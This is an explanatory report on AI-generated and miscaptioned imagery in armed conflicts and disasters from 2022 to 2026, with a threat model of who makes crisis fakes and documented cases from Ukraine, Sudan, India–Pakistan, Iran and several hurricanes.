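# Synthetic media in armed conflicts and breaking crises: documented cases, routes into the news, and points of intervention

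## What is a threat model for synthetic media in a crisis?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has wholly or partly generated. Since 2022 the tools for making them have become ordinary consumer software that can generate a scene from a typed description. Some people pass the results off as news pictures, which does the most damage when a war, disaster or attack has just begun and hardly anyone can check them.

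A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, why, with what means, by what route and to whom. Software engineers write them to find the weak points of a program before an attacker does. Threat models are also useful for false crisis pictures because the phrase "AI fakes" covers both a person who earns money per view and a state propaganda office. A measure that puts the first out of business may have no effect on the second.

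### Four kinds of false picture

When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, social media filled with false footage. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, some of it came from the war in Ukraine or from video games, and some was invented. False crisis pictures come in four kinds, and anyone checking one needs to know which kind it is.

A fully generated picture does not record a real event. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how synthetic images come to pass as evidence, cites a video of a fabricated bridge collapse in the Chinese city of Chongqing. Chinese authorities detained the person who published it, although the post labeled the video as AI-generated.

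A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, mentions a fake video of a US senator supporting a Taiwanese political party. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, could dismiss it without software because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry, and there was none. Deepfakes also have a weakness that invented scenes lack, because the person shown can deny them. In a war, that denial may come slowly because leaders go into hiding.

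An AI-enhanced image is a genuine picture that someone has sharpened or altered with AI. The software fills in detail the camera never recorded. In March 2026 several outlets published a crisp photograph of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man, moments after parachuting from his jet. The encounter appears to have been real, but the pilot has four fingers on each hand in the photograph.

Miscaptioned footage, which requires no AI, is genuine footage or a video game clip that someone presents as showing a different event. On the first day of the Iran war, an account on X posted a video of two jets bombing a city and dodging anti-aircraft fire. According to PC Gamer's *Once again, Arma 3 gameplay is being passed around as real combat*, the video came from *Arma 3*, a military simulation game, and a South Korean YouTube channel had uploaded a nearly identical clip, marked as a game,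 in December 2024.

Mislabelling of this sort is much older than generative AI. Wu and colleagues list misleading captions, staging and darkroom editing among the long-standing reasons to doubt a photograph. In 2022, when no public tool could generate a convincing battle, two Romanian news channels broadcast clips from the video game *Arma 3* as footage of the war in Ukraine. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that a former defence minister analysed the footage on one of the channels as if it were real.

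Whether AI made a piece of media and whether the event it shows happened are therefore separate questions, and the answers often differ. The pilot photograph contains a hidden watermark that identifies output from Google's AI tools, but a pilot did come down in Kuwait. An accurate test for AI would not flag the jet clip, but the clip's caption was false. The Chongqing post disclosed its origin.

### The information gap

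The information gap is the period after an event when demand for pictures and facts exceeds the reliable supply. Most news has almost no such gap. A budget speech comes with a transcript and accredited photographers, so an editor loses little by waiting an hour to check a picture of it.

When a missile strikes at night, millions of people want to see it at once, but the few who could show it may be in a shelter. Reporters make the shortage worse because they need something to publish while they wait for facts. Crisis-communication researchers have studied this lack of information for decades, and *Dealing with external stakeholders during the crisis* repeats a practitioner's summary of it: "In the absence of information, misinformation becomes news." Making a fake also takes fewer resources than authenticating a picture, as *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) points out, so fakes become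 available before authenticated images do.

Governments often widen the information gap themselves. *World Disasters Report 2026*, from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes authorities that withhold or delay critical information in emergencies, and warns that internet shutdowns cut people off from news that could save their lives. In the report, two staff members of the digital-rights group Access Now say that shutdowns, broken connections and false information during the 2023 floods in north-eastern Libya together delayed aid and greatly raised the number of casualties. Their account relies on testimony from Libyan journalists and activists, and nobody has separated any deaths this caused from those the floods would have caused anyway.

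The audience differs too, because people in a crisis act on what they see. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, a false rumour spread that the Yarseli Dam had cracked and was about to burst. Residents fled and search teams stopped work in the area, according to CyberPeace's *The Weaponisation of Grief*. The rumour apparently spread without a picture, which is a reason not to blame AI for every panic, but a fake video of water coming through the concrete would probably have made this one worse.

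People who make political deepfakes seem to know when to release them. Daepp and colleagues found that political deepfakes in Taiwan and India clustered in short windows when people had not yet settled on what was true, such as border skirmishes and the media blackouts before elections. Even then, a fake had to resemble something the audience already thought plausible.

### Who does the checking

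Community Notes is the main public correction system on X. Users write short notes under misleading posts, and other users rate them. To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean recent record. New members can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only members can see it.

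A simple majority does not get a note published. X wants agreement between people who usually disagree, and it looks for that agreement with a formula that Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Each real rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, and X fits the other quantities to all the ratings every hour. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that support, and the rest counts as helpfulness. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

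The formula also favours notes that many people have rated. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero, so a note with *k* real ratings needs average support of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*), where "support" is the part of each rating that the other terms do not explain. The minimum is about 0.76 with ten ratings and about 0.44 with a hundred. This protects X against a handful of friends pushing a note through, but a correct note on a new post also has to wait for enough ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that ratings per note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of submitted notes grew 1.59 times.

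About 9% of notes ever reach the public, on average 26 hours after the post, according to earlier research cited by Laprevotte. Of the notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, 30% later disappeared, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Brookings points out that in a crisis such as a war, a company can reassign its own moderators within the hour but cannot order volunteers to contribute. Published notes can also contain errors. The note under the jet video correctly described it as game footage but named the wrong game.

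Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states that notes are visible only in the United States, with tests under way in 16 Latin American countries, so users in Kuwait or Tel Aviv do not currently see them. It also states that a note does not reduce a post's reach.

Photo agencies work earlier in the chain, licensing pictures to news outlets, many of which subscribe because they cannot afford photographers everywhere. Agencies employ their own photographers and also distribute pictures from other agencies. For example, Brookings illustrated its article on the Iran war with a photograph credited to "Morteza Nikoubazl/NurPhoto via Reuters Connect", which means that Nikoubazl took it for NurPhoto and Reuters distributed it through its platform. The photograph is real and shows a woman in Tehran holding up an AI-generated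 portrait of Iran's new supreme leader. Sharing pictures between agencies lets a small outlet publish pictures from places it could never reach. But the outlet trusts the distributor, which in turn trusts the supplier, so a single mistake near the start can reach every subscriber.

Open-source investigation is a slower, more careful alternative in which investigators check an event against public material such as maps, satellite pictures, shadows and other people's footage. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how fact-checkers at the news agency AFP examined the picture of the kneeling pilot. A detection tool found Google's watermark, and a hasty checker would have called the picture a fake. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy on the messaging app Telegram that matched the sharp version exactly. A video of the same scene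 had been circulating since 2 March, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and news outlets reported that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. The blurry picture was probably the original.

Miscaptioned footage can be much easier to debunk, because one earlier upload is enough to disprove the caption. A fully generated scene is harder because it has no original to find. The investigator has to show that the real place looks different, or that nobody else nearby recorded an event dozens of people should have seen.

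### Five questions

Threat modelling comes from computer security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, reduces it to asking what one is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether one did a good enough job. Propaganda researchers have a more closely related tool in the ABCDE framework (actor, behaviour, content, degree, effect), which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) set out for analysing influence operations, meaning coordinated and often covert efforts to change what an audience believes or does. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, now uses it in the field, and its *ABCDE analysis framework* lists questions for staff under each letter.

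ABCDE works well for describing a campaign already in progress. Someone who wants to stop a fake also has to know what its maker depends on and who passes it on. The five questions for a crisis picture are therefore who makes it, what they want, what tools and accounts they need, what route it takes, and what harm follows. The answers to the third and fourth help identify chokepoints, the stages that many fakes must pass through and where one actor's decision can stop or slow them.

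In a hypothetical case, a twelve-second video appears on X an hour after an air strike on a city. It shows a hospital in flames with patients at the upper windows, but the hospital is undamaged.

Suppose the maker is a man in a distant country who posts about whichever war is drawing attention, to make money. X shares revenue with users according to how often people view their posts, and posting to earn that revenue is called engagement farming. He needs a consumer video generator and an account that qualifies for payment. With luck, a bigger account reposts the clip, a news aggregator picks it up, and a television producer with nothing else to show airs it as "unverified". Although he did not intend it, relatives of patients then drive across a city under bombardment, ambulances divert to a hospital that is already full, and a crowd or a general starts to talk about revenge.

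This man's payments from X are a point of intervention. X suspends users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they post AI-generated conflict videos without disclosing it. Brookings notes that enforcement relies on metadata, which anyone can strip from a file, and on Community Notes, which seldom appear. As Brookings describes it, the rule would not apply to him if he had used a clip from the video game *Arma 3*, because game footage is not AI-generated.

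A state intelligence service might use the same video to make the world blame its enemy. Losing a share of advertising revenue would not deter it. It can run openly downloadable models on its own computers, where no company can refuse a request, and it can replace an account as soon as X closes it. It still needs somebody credible to repeat the story, so the decisions that matter become those of editors, photo agencies and officials with large followings.

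A third maker might be a well-known local influencer who supports one side and uses an app on his phone. He could lose his reputation, the police could reach him, and his app may block requests for images of burning patients.

| Maker | Wants | Depends on | Where others can stop or slow the fake | What barely matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement farmer abroad | Money per view | A consumer generator and an account that earns | Payment rules | Laws of the country at war |
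| State influence operation | Blame for the enemy | Its own software, disposable accounts, a credible repeater | Newsrooms, photo agencies, officials | Payment rules, app refusals |
| Local influencer | Support for a cause | A phone app and a trusted name | App refusals, the law, reputation | Payment rules, if he earns nothing from views |

The best evidence for this pattern comes from Daepp and colleagues. Indian influencers told them that they avoided deceptive AI content because they feared prosecution and losing clients, while anonymous and foreign accounts had little to fear from either. Refusals built into AI tools similarly stopped casual users, and AI pictures from a border conflict in India showed at most cartoonish blood, but technically skilled people ran their own models. Small obstacles could still deter people if they revealed who the user was. Fact-checkers in India thought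 that voice-cloning with ElevenLabs dropped off once the company charged a dollar a month, because payment tied each user to an identified account.

The study is a limited guide to war. Its 72 interviewees spoke between December 2023 and June 2024, around the time of national elections, and the Indian interviews dealt broadly with AI and digital communication. The content creators it interviewed were all domestic, the group with the most to lose, so the study's evidence on foreign operators comes from the people trying to catch them. The general pattern still seems sound, if only because a court cannot easily reach someone it cannot name or extradite.

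Applying the model in the first hour is harder, because the hospital video looks the same whoever made it. Investigators may need weeks to trace the maker, and sometimes they never do. A producer deciding whether to air the clip cannot wait that long, but she only needs to know whether the hospital is on fire. Wu and colleagues recommend asking the emergency services or a local source whom the newsroom has contacted independently. If the phone network is down, she may have to leave the video out.

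## What has been fabricated in recent wars?

Nobody keeps a complete register of wartime fakes. Fact-checkers and reporters keep lists, usually starting from posts that are already spreading or that readers send in. The Indian site BOOM, for example, checked the video described in Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* after readers forwarded it to a tip line. According to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, the British charity Full Fact listed at least 20 widely shared fakes from the start of the 2026 Iran war and warned that these were a fraction of the total.

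Such lists favour fakes that spread widely, used languages the checkers read, and had a flaw somebody could point to, and they omit any fake that fooled everyone. They can therefore prove that a particular fake existed, but they are weak evidence of how common fakes were or what share of false pictures came from AI.

### Ukraine, 2022

On the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion, social media users shared a video of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a mythical Ukrainian fighter ace. Ukraine's defence ministry also tweeted the footage, which came from the flight game *Digital Combat Simulator*. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) report that most false footage in those days was old video from earlier fighting in Ukraine. They describe their paper, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, as the first empirical study of deepfakes in wartime propaganda.

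The best-known deepfake of the war appeared three weeks later, on 16 March 2022, when hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They changed its news ticker to a message, supposedly from President Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. They also put a video about a minute long on the channel's website, in which a rendering of Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy whose metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Users of the Russian network VKontakte then spread it further. Twomey and colleagues date the hack to 14 March, but DFRLab and Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), both writing on 16 March, date it to that day.

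Viewers could tell the video was fake without forensic analysis because the accent was wrong and the head looked unnatural. Zelensky replied on Telegram that Ukraine would not lay down its arms. Ukrainian military intelligence had warned the public about state-made deepfakes earlier that month. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video. KHOU, a Houston television station, put its combined views in the hundreds of thousands, which is small by the standards of later wars. Russia was suspected, but Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence of who was responsible.

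The break-in probably helped this fake more than the imagery did, because it let the hackers present the clip under a national broadcaster's name. Someone posting it from an unfamiliar account would have had to explain where it came from.

Two other cases from 2022 are less clear. In early March a Reddit user posted a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing peace and said openly that it was fake. A version appeared on Twitter on 18 March, and news agencies reported on that one. In June the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said that a deepfake of Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, had fooled them on video calls. Two Russian pranksters, Vovan and Lexus, claimed responsibility without explaining their method. Twomey and colleagues think the pair more likely stitched together or lip-synced clips from an old interview than used a deepfake in the usual sense. One reason is that the fake mayor insisted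 on speaking Russian, although Klitschko speaks fluent German.

People also dismissed genuine footage as fake. Researchers who studied 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine, all from the first seven months of 2022, found that much of the misinformation came from such claims. They searched only in English, German and French, so the result is weak evidence of what Ukrainians or Russians believed.

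### Gaza and Sudan, 2023

By October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza, anyone could generate a convincing still image. Yet AI accounted for only a small fraction of the false claims early in that war, according to Brookings. Older methods were still easier, and video generators could not yet produce a street battle that looked real on close viewing. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, debunked footage from the game *Arma* that was presented as showing the war in Gaza, as it had during the war in Ukraine, according to *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025).

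In late August 2023, an anonymous TikTok account began posting "leaked recordings" of Omar al-Bashir, the Sudanese president whom the army had overthrown in 2019. The army had been fighting a rival paramilitary force since April. The BBC reported in October that the voice was fake and that the account's dozens of clips had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. One recording matched a Facebook broadcast that a Sudanese commentator had made shortly before, so somebody had apparently used software to convert the commentator's voice into Bashir's.

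Bashir was reportedly ill and had not appeared in public for about a year, so he could not respond on Telegram the same afternoon, as Zelensky had. A sound recording is also harder to check than a video because it has no skyline to compare with a map or lip movements to examine. In this case, a listener had to recognise the speech itself.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries exchanged fire for about four days. On the second day, a fabricated video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, regretfully confirmed the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets.

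Several Indian newsrooms took the clip as a confession. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that News18 Bangla had broadcast part of it and that the *Times of India*, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* had published stories based on it. Three of the four later removed their reports. The *Times of India* rewrote its story, but the web address still contained the original headline.

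Alt News and BOOM each ran reverse image searches on frames of the video and traced them to a real press conference on 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order, wearing the same clothes. Alt News then ran the video through a commercial detector, which rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the visuals only 3%. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told BOOM that the voice was artificial and out of sync with the mouth.

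The 3% matters because almost everything on screen was genuine, including the room, the uniform and the man, so a checker who examined only the picture could have passed it. The forger also needed less help than in 2022, because broadcasters picked up the video themselves and no one had to hack them.

Invented scenes circulated alongside the deepfake. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public radio, described an AI image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in rubble, which drew millions of views, and another fake suggesting that Pakistan's prime minister had admitted defeat. The largest tally comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), which examined 437 misleading posts on X. Verified accounts, which can buy their badge, published 179 of the posts, and only 73 of the 437 carried a Community Note. The posts included old and miscaptioned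 footage, so not all were AI fakes. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from ISD, a London research institute that studies extremism, also found unmoderated false claims with millions of views, some of which had reached national news.

On 7 May the Indian Hindi-language channel Aaj Tak showed missiles that it said were hitting terrorist sites in Bahawalpur, Pakistan. The footage was real but showed Israeli air strikes on Gaza, and it came from a Sputnik Armenia report of October 2023, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026).

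### Israel and Iran, June 2025

When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the staff of Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, prepared for the usual old photographs with new captions but found none. In Factnameh's *The First AI War*, they explain that residents of Tehran had posted so much footage that there was no shortage of real images. The false claims that day were instead about genuine material, with people insisting that a real photograph of a body in the rubble came from Syria.

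The AI fakes appeared within a day or so, once Iran had fired missiles back. Most of them showed Israel, perhaps partly because its military censor restricts pictures of impact sites. The timing also mattered, because Google had released Veo 3, which generates realistic video with sound from a typed description, only the month before.

The clip that gave the genre its name appeared on the X account of the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state. It was captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" and showed a city in ruins from the air. Factnameh traced it to an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly posts imaginary destruction. The newspaper left the post up even after Factnameh debunked it and it received a Community Note. Three Iranian outlets, Fars News, Nour News and *Shargh*, then published a compilation of Tel Aviv "before and after" the war, with nearly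 all of the footage AI-generated.

Other clips had similar origins. AFP's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025) reports that the agency's fact-checkers traced videos of a devastated Tel Aviv and its airport to a TikTok account that makes AI content. Another *Tehran Times* video still had the Veo mark in the corner. Xataka On's *Iran and Israel Are Waging Another War Behind the Scenes* traced one bombing clip to an account that described itself as "Resistance with Artificial Intelligence". Several of these makers did little to hide their use of AI, and viewers were deceived mainly after someone else reposted the clips as news.

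The longest-lasting fabrication was Iran's claim to have shot down several Israeli F-35 stealth fighters. State television showed a photograph of a wreck, but the Star of David was in the wrong place, the engine was glaring, and the grass around the crash was untouched. Factnameh ran the photograph through a detection tool, which classified it as AI-generated with 98% certainty. A second picture showed a jet half-buried in sand, far out of scale with the crowd beside it. Officials kept repeating the claim until 10 July, when state television withdrew it and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

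BBC Verify reported the largest reach figure from this war in *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. The three most-watched fake videos it had found had more than 100 million combined views across several platforms. This is a loose measure of exposure, since someone who saw the same clip on TikTok and X is counted twice. It also includes people who laughed at the videos as well as those who believed them.

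After the United States joined the bombing on 21 June, the same mixture of material circulated. Tuquero checked a video of lightning striking a plume of smoke, which an X account called "Ukraine Front Line" presented as proof of a nuclear explosion. A YouTube channel that makes only AI videos had uploaded it on 18 June, three days before the attack. Other posts showed a B-2 bomber from a flight simulator, an explosion from a 2024 Ukrainian attack on Russia, and supposed "anti-war" crowds who had actually marched in the "No Kings" protests a week earlier.

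Israel's supporters also shared fakes. The BBC reported that they mainly shared old clips of Iranian protests, presenting them as new support for the Israeli campaign. Factnameh found an AI video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!", and news outlets picked up an AI-made video of the strike on Tehran's Evin Prison. Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon (2025), in the *New York Times*, describe propaganda and covert operations by both governments, some aided by AI.

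During a communications blackout, Israel was sending residents of Tehran real evacuation warnings, often vague and in the middle of the night. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated among these warnings, according to Alimardani and Rigot (2026) in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. These fakes could have been more dangerous to the people receiving them than more visible ones. The paper gives no count, and such messages leave few public traces, so fact-checkers' lists probably miss most of them.

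### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Within hours people were sharing an AI-generated picture of him between two American drug-enforcement agents. Google's watermark detector flagged the image. The fake spread easily because the capture was real and people wanted to see it. Later that day President Trump posted a genuine photograph of Maduro aboard a US warship.

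Eight weeks later, the Iran war produced the longest list of fabrications so far. Thompson (2026) reported in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* that the *New York Times* had identified more than 110 unique AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks. They showed Israelis cowering during explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead, American warships under missile and torpedo attack, and invented soldiers protesting against the war. The newspaper estimated their audience in the millions on X, TikTok and Facebook, but could not count what was shared on private messaging apps.

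The *Times* counted each of the 110 fabrications once, however many accounts posted it. A count of posts would have been far higher, and a single popular clip could have raised it. BBC Verify, for example, found one fabricated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. The 110 is also a minimum, since it covers only what one newsroom found.

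Dale's CNN article *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* lists similar fakes, including US special forces held at gunpoint, a panicked crowd at a Tel Aviv airport, a convoy of American troops inside Iran, a downed US plane paraded through Tehran, and the US embassy in Saudi Arabia on fire. Many of the fakes are cinematic. The *Times* observed that genuine combat footage is mostly distant and shot at night, whereas the AI versions have mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

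Most of the fabrications served Iran, according to a study, also cited by The Decoder, by Cyabra, an analytics firm founded in Israel. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, saw an effort to exaggerate Iran's strength and the damage to America's allies. Cyabra's Israeli origins call for some caution, but in other lists, too, most fabrications favored Iran. Those lists also contain many that favored the other side, as in this selection from fact-checkers' reports, including Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* and Mediaite's *BBC Fact-Checker Outs Mark Levin’s Israeli Strike Clips as ‘AI-Generated’*.

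| What the fake showed | Who shared it | Whom it flattered | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles raining on an Israeli city, filmed from a window | Telegram channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Iran | Nearly identical rooftops in a repeating pattern (Factnameh) |
| Israeli fighter jets on fire | Social media accounts | Iran | Impossible aircraft shapes; firefighters hosing undamaged areas (Factnameh) |
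| A blood-spattered schoolbag | Iran's embassy in Austria | Iran | Google's hidden watermark (EBU) |
| A Revolutionary Guard fleeing with his family | Social media accounts | Iran's enemies | A shadow that vanishes; a number plate in the wrong format (Factnameh) |
| Guards showing passports on their way to Afghanistan | Social media accounts | Iran's enemies | Unreadable text; a misplaced emblem (Factnameh) |
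| Guards at their computers as bombs hit, on security cameras | Fox News host Mark Levin, among others | The United States and Israel | A BBC journalist found that all but one of the clips were AI-generated (Mediaite) |
| Explosions along a street in Tehran | Persian and foreign accounts | Unclear | Unreadable shop signs; missiles that rise after impact (Factnameh) |

These examples are on the list partly because of the details in the fourth column. A fake with a plausible number plate and legible shop signs would have been much harder to include.

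The security-camera montage is the most instructive of them. Its one real clip was from the previous year and came from an Iranian regular army air-defence base in Tabriz, according to Mediaite and CNN. A viewer who recognised that clip might reasonably have trusted the rest.

Governments published synthetic material under their own names. Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which the Israeli prime minister urged Iranians to take to the streets, speaking in Farsi, a language he does not know. The EBU reported that fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found the picture was real and the audio AI-generated, with some lip-sync errors. The video is a deepfake by the usual definition, although Netanyahu published it himself and presumably stood by the message.

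A strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 160 people, most of them children. The schoolbag image is harder to excuse because there were genuine pictures to use instead. Mahsa Alimardani, who studies Iran at the Oxford Internet Institute, told PolitiFact that by illustrating real deaths with invented images, the regime had helped those who denied the bombing. Opposition accounts did call a genuine photograph of the children's graves AI-generated.

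Much of the 2026 material follows this pattern, attaching false pictures to real events. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died in the first day's strikes, and people circulated an AI image of his body under rubble. Iran hit a US radar site in Qatar and the US Navy's base in Bahrain, and fabricated satellite pictures then exaggerated the damage. Other fakes showed invented events, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames. AI images also showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, though the US said it was undamaged. A fake of a real strike is more awkward to debunk than an invented event, because the fact-checker has to reject the picture while confirming that the attack happened.

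People also continued to pass off old footage as new. Factnameh found that footage presented as the aftermath of Iranian missile strikes showed a crowd fleeing through Tel Aviv's Habima Square after a false alarm in April 2025, and ruins from the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. A clip said to show an attack on the US embassy in Riyadh showed an earlier car accident. Some pictures that were very likely AI-generated also reached German newsrooms through the photo agency SalamPix.

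The fakes continued after the first weeks. In April 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories identified a video of US soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway as AI-generated and traced it to TikTok. President Trump posted the video on his own network on 15 November, according to *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026), an article in the strongly anti-Trump outlet Raw Story.

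### What changed between the wars

The Zelensky deepfake depended on one famous face and the hack of a television station. In May 2025, a forger could put new words into a genuine press conference and wait for newsrooms to find it. By June 2025, people without special skills were generating fake scenes of whole cities in ruins, and by March 2026 these were varied enough that a newspaper could list more than a hundred examples. On the fifth day of the Iran war, BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the war might already have set the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict.

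He was probably right, but the available numbers are not enough to prove it. Nobody published a tally for 2022, Gaza or June 2025 using the same method as the *Times*. BBC Verify's figures of over 100 million views in 2025 and hundreds of millions in 2026 are not comparable, because the first covers three videos and the second covers "numerous examples". Some of the increase must also come from better detection, since newsrooms had larger verification teams by 2026 and Google's watermark had made the output of its own tools easier to catch. The change in kind is better established than the change in quantity, because a single example is enough to show that something has become possible.

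The move from faces to scenes also removed the quickest remedy, a denial from the person shown. Deepfakes of individuals have continued, though. In the war in Ukraine, where this record began, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims, reported deepfakes of lawmakers in August 2026. Lawmakers can deny them too, but far fewer people will be listening than for a denial from Zelensky. In November a fake video of the Kerch bridge, which joins Russia to occupied Crimea, circulated. Ukraine has attacked the bridge several times since 2022, so viewers had little reason to be surprised by new footage of it.

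## What has been fabricated after disasters and attacks?

Early pictures are as scarce after an earthquake or a shooting as after an air strike, and people fill the gap with the same mixture of invented scenes, doctored photographs and old footage. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in May 2023 was an early example. A natural disaster has no warring sides, so more of the fakes usually come from people who want views than in a war, and many who share them feel sorry for the victims or want to warn their friends. People in the path of a storm also need accurate information sooner than people following a distant war, because they have to decide whether to leave and, afterwards, where to apply for help.

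Foreign propagandists sometimes spread false claims about disasters too. After the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the US disaster agency FEMA saw accounts linked to China spreading a rumour that a "weather weapon" had started the fires, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026).

### Storms, fires and earthquakes

Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in late September 2024. Within days, millions of people had seen pictures of a crying girl in a rescue boat, clutching a puppy. KGW's *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene* (2024) reports that fact-checkers traced one version to a 1 October post on X by a user who often shares conservative content, but could not tell whether that user had made it. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of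 child and puppy* (2024) points instead to Patriots.win, a pro-Trump forum. No news outlet or rescue agency had published the pictures, and nobody could name the girl or the place. The dog, the boat and the life jacket differed between pictures.

Many people shared the image to attack the Biden administration's response to the storm. Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post after X users added a Community Note (Huo, 2024, *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*). Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, kept hers up. She wrote that she did not know where the photo came from and that it did not matter, because it stood for real suffering. A correction can do little to persuade someone with that view to take an image down.

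In January 2025, while fires burned across Los Angeles, people circulated AI images of the Hollywood sign in flames, although the sign was undamaged. That July, users presented AI montages of the Texas floods as real reporting, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025).

Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in late October 2025, was the first big natural disaster after OpenAI released a new version of its video generator, Sora. AFP found dozens of fakes, most with Sora's visible watermark, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. One showed sharks in a hotel pool, and another showed Kingston's airport in ruins. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025) reports that these and similar videos were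 viewed millions of times. Chan and Sobhan found a copy of the shark video with the mark of a TikTok account in the Dominican Republic. The account's owner advertises "AI visual effects", but the video was not on the account's page.

Some makers disclosed that their content was fabricated. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* explains that the video first appeared on TikTok with a caption calling it an AI simulation, but people who later shared it left out the caption. The Miami Herald's *After Hurricane Melissa, a flood of damage* reports that a fake picture of a wrecked hospital drew tens of thousands of shares and likes on X and appeared in a *New Zealand Herald* story until the paper removed it.

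The calmer videos may have been more dangerous than the ones showing sharks. Some showed Jamaicans partying, swimming or jet-skiing as a Category 5 storm approached. In one, an old man shouted that he would not move "for a little breeze", and a viewer prayed for the man's house and mango tree. Dana Morris Dixon, the minister for education and information, told Jamaicans that many of the videos in her WhatsApp groups were fake and asked them to follow official channels. TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen videos after AFP reported them.

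Old footage has also been passed off as new. Before Hurricane Melissa came ashore in Jamaica, a TikTok compilation with 1.8 million views purported to show the storm striking the island. PolitiFact's *These clips don’t show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* traced the clips to Oklahoma, Italy and Mexico, among other places.

The same mixture followed the disasters of 2026. After a landslide hit a New Zealand campground in January, Facebook pages based in Vietnam posted collages of children and wrapped bodies captioned "Tragic breaking news", according to AAP's *Facebook pages peddle AI images of NZ landslide disaster*. Two earthquakes killed well over a thousand people in Venezuela on 24 June, and Fact Crescendo's *Multiple Viral Videos Falsely Linked to the Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026) identifies AI clips and years-old videos from other countries among the most widely shared scenes. In September,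 fabricated warnings that severe weather was about to hit various American states went viral, according to Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026).

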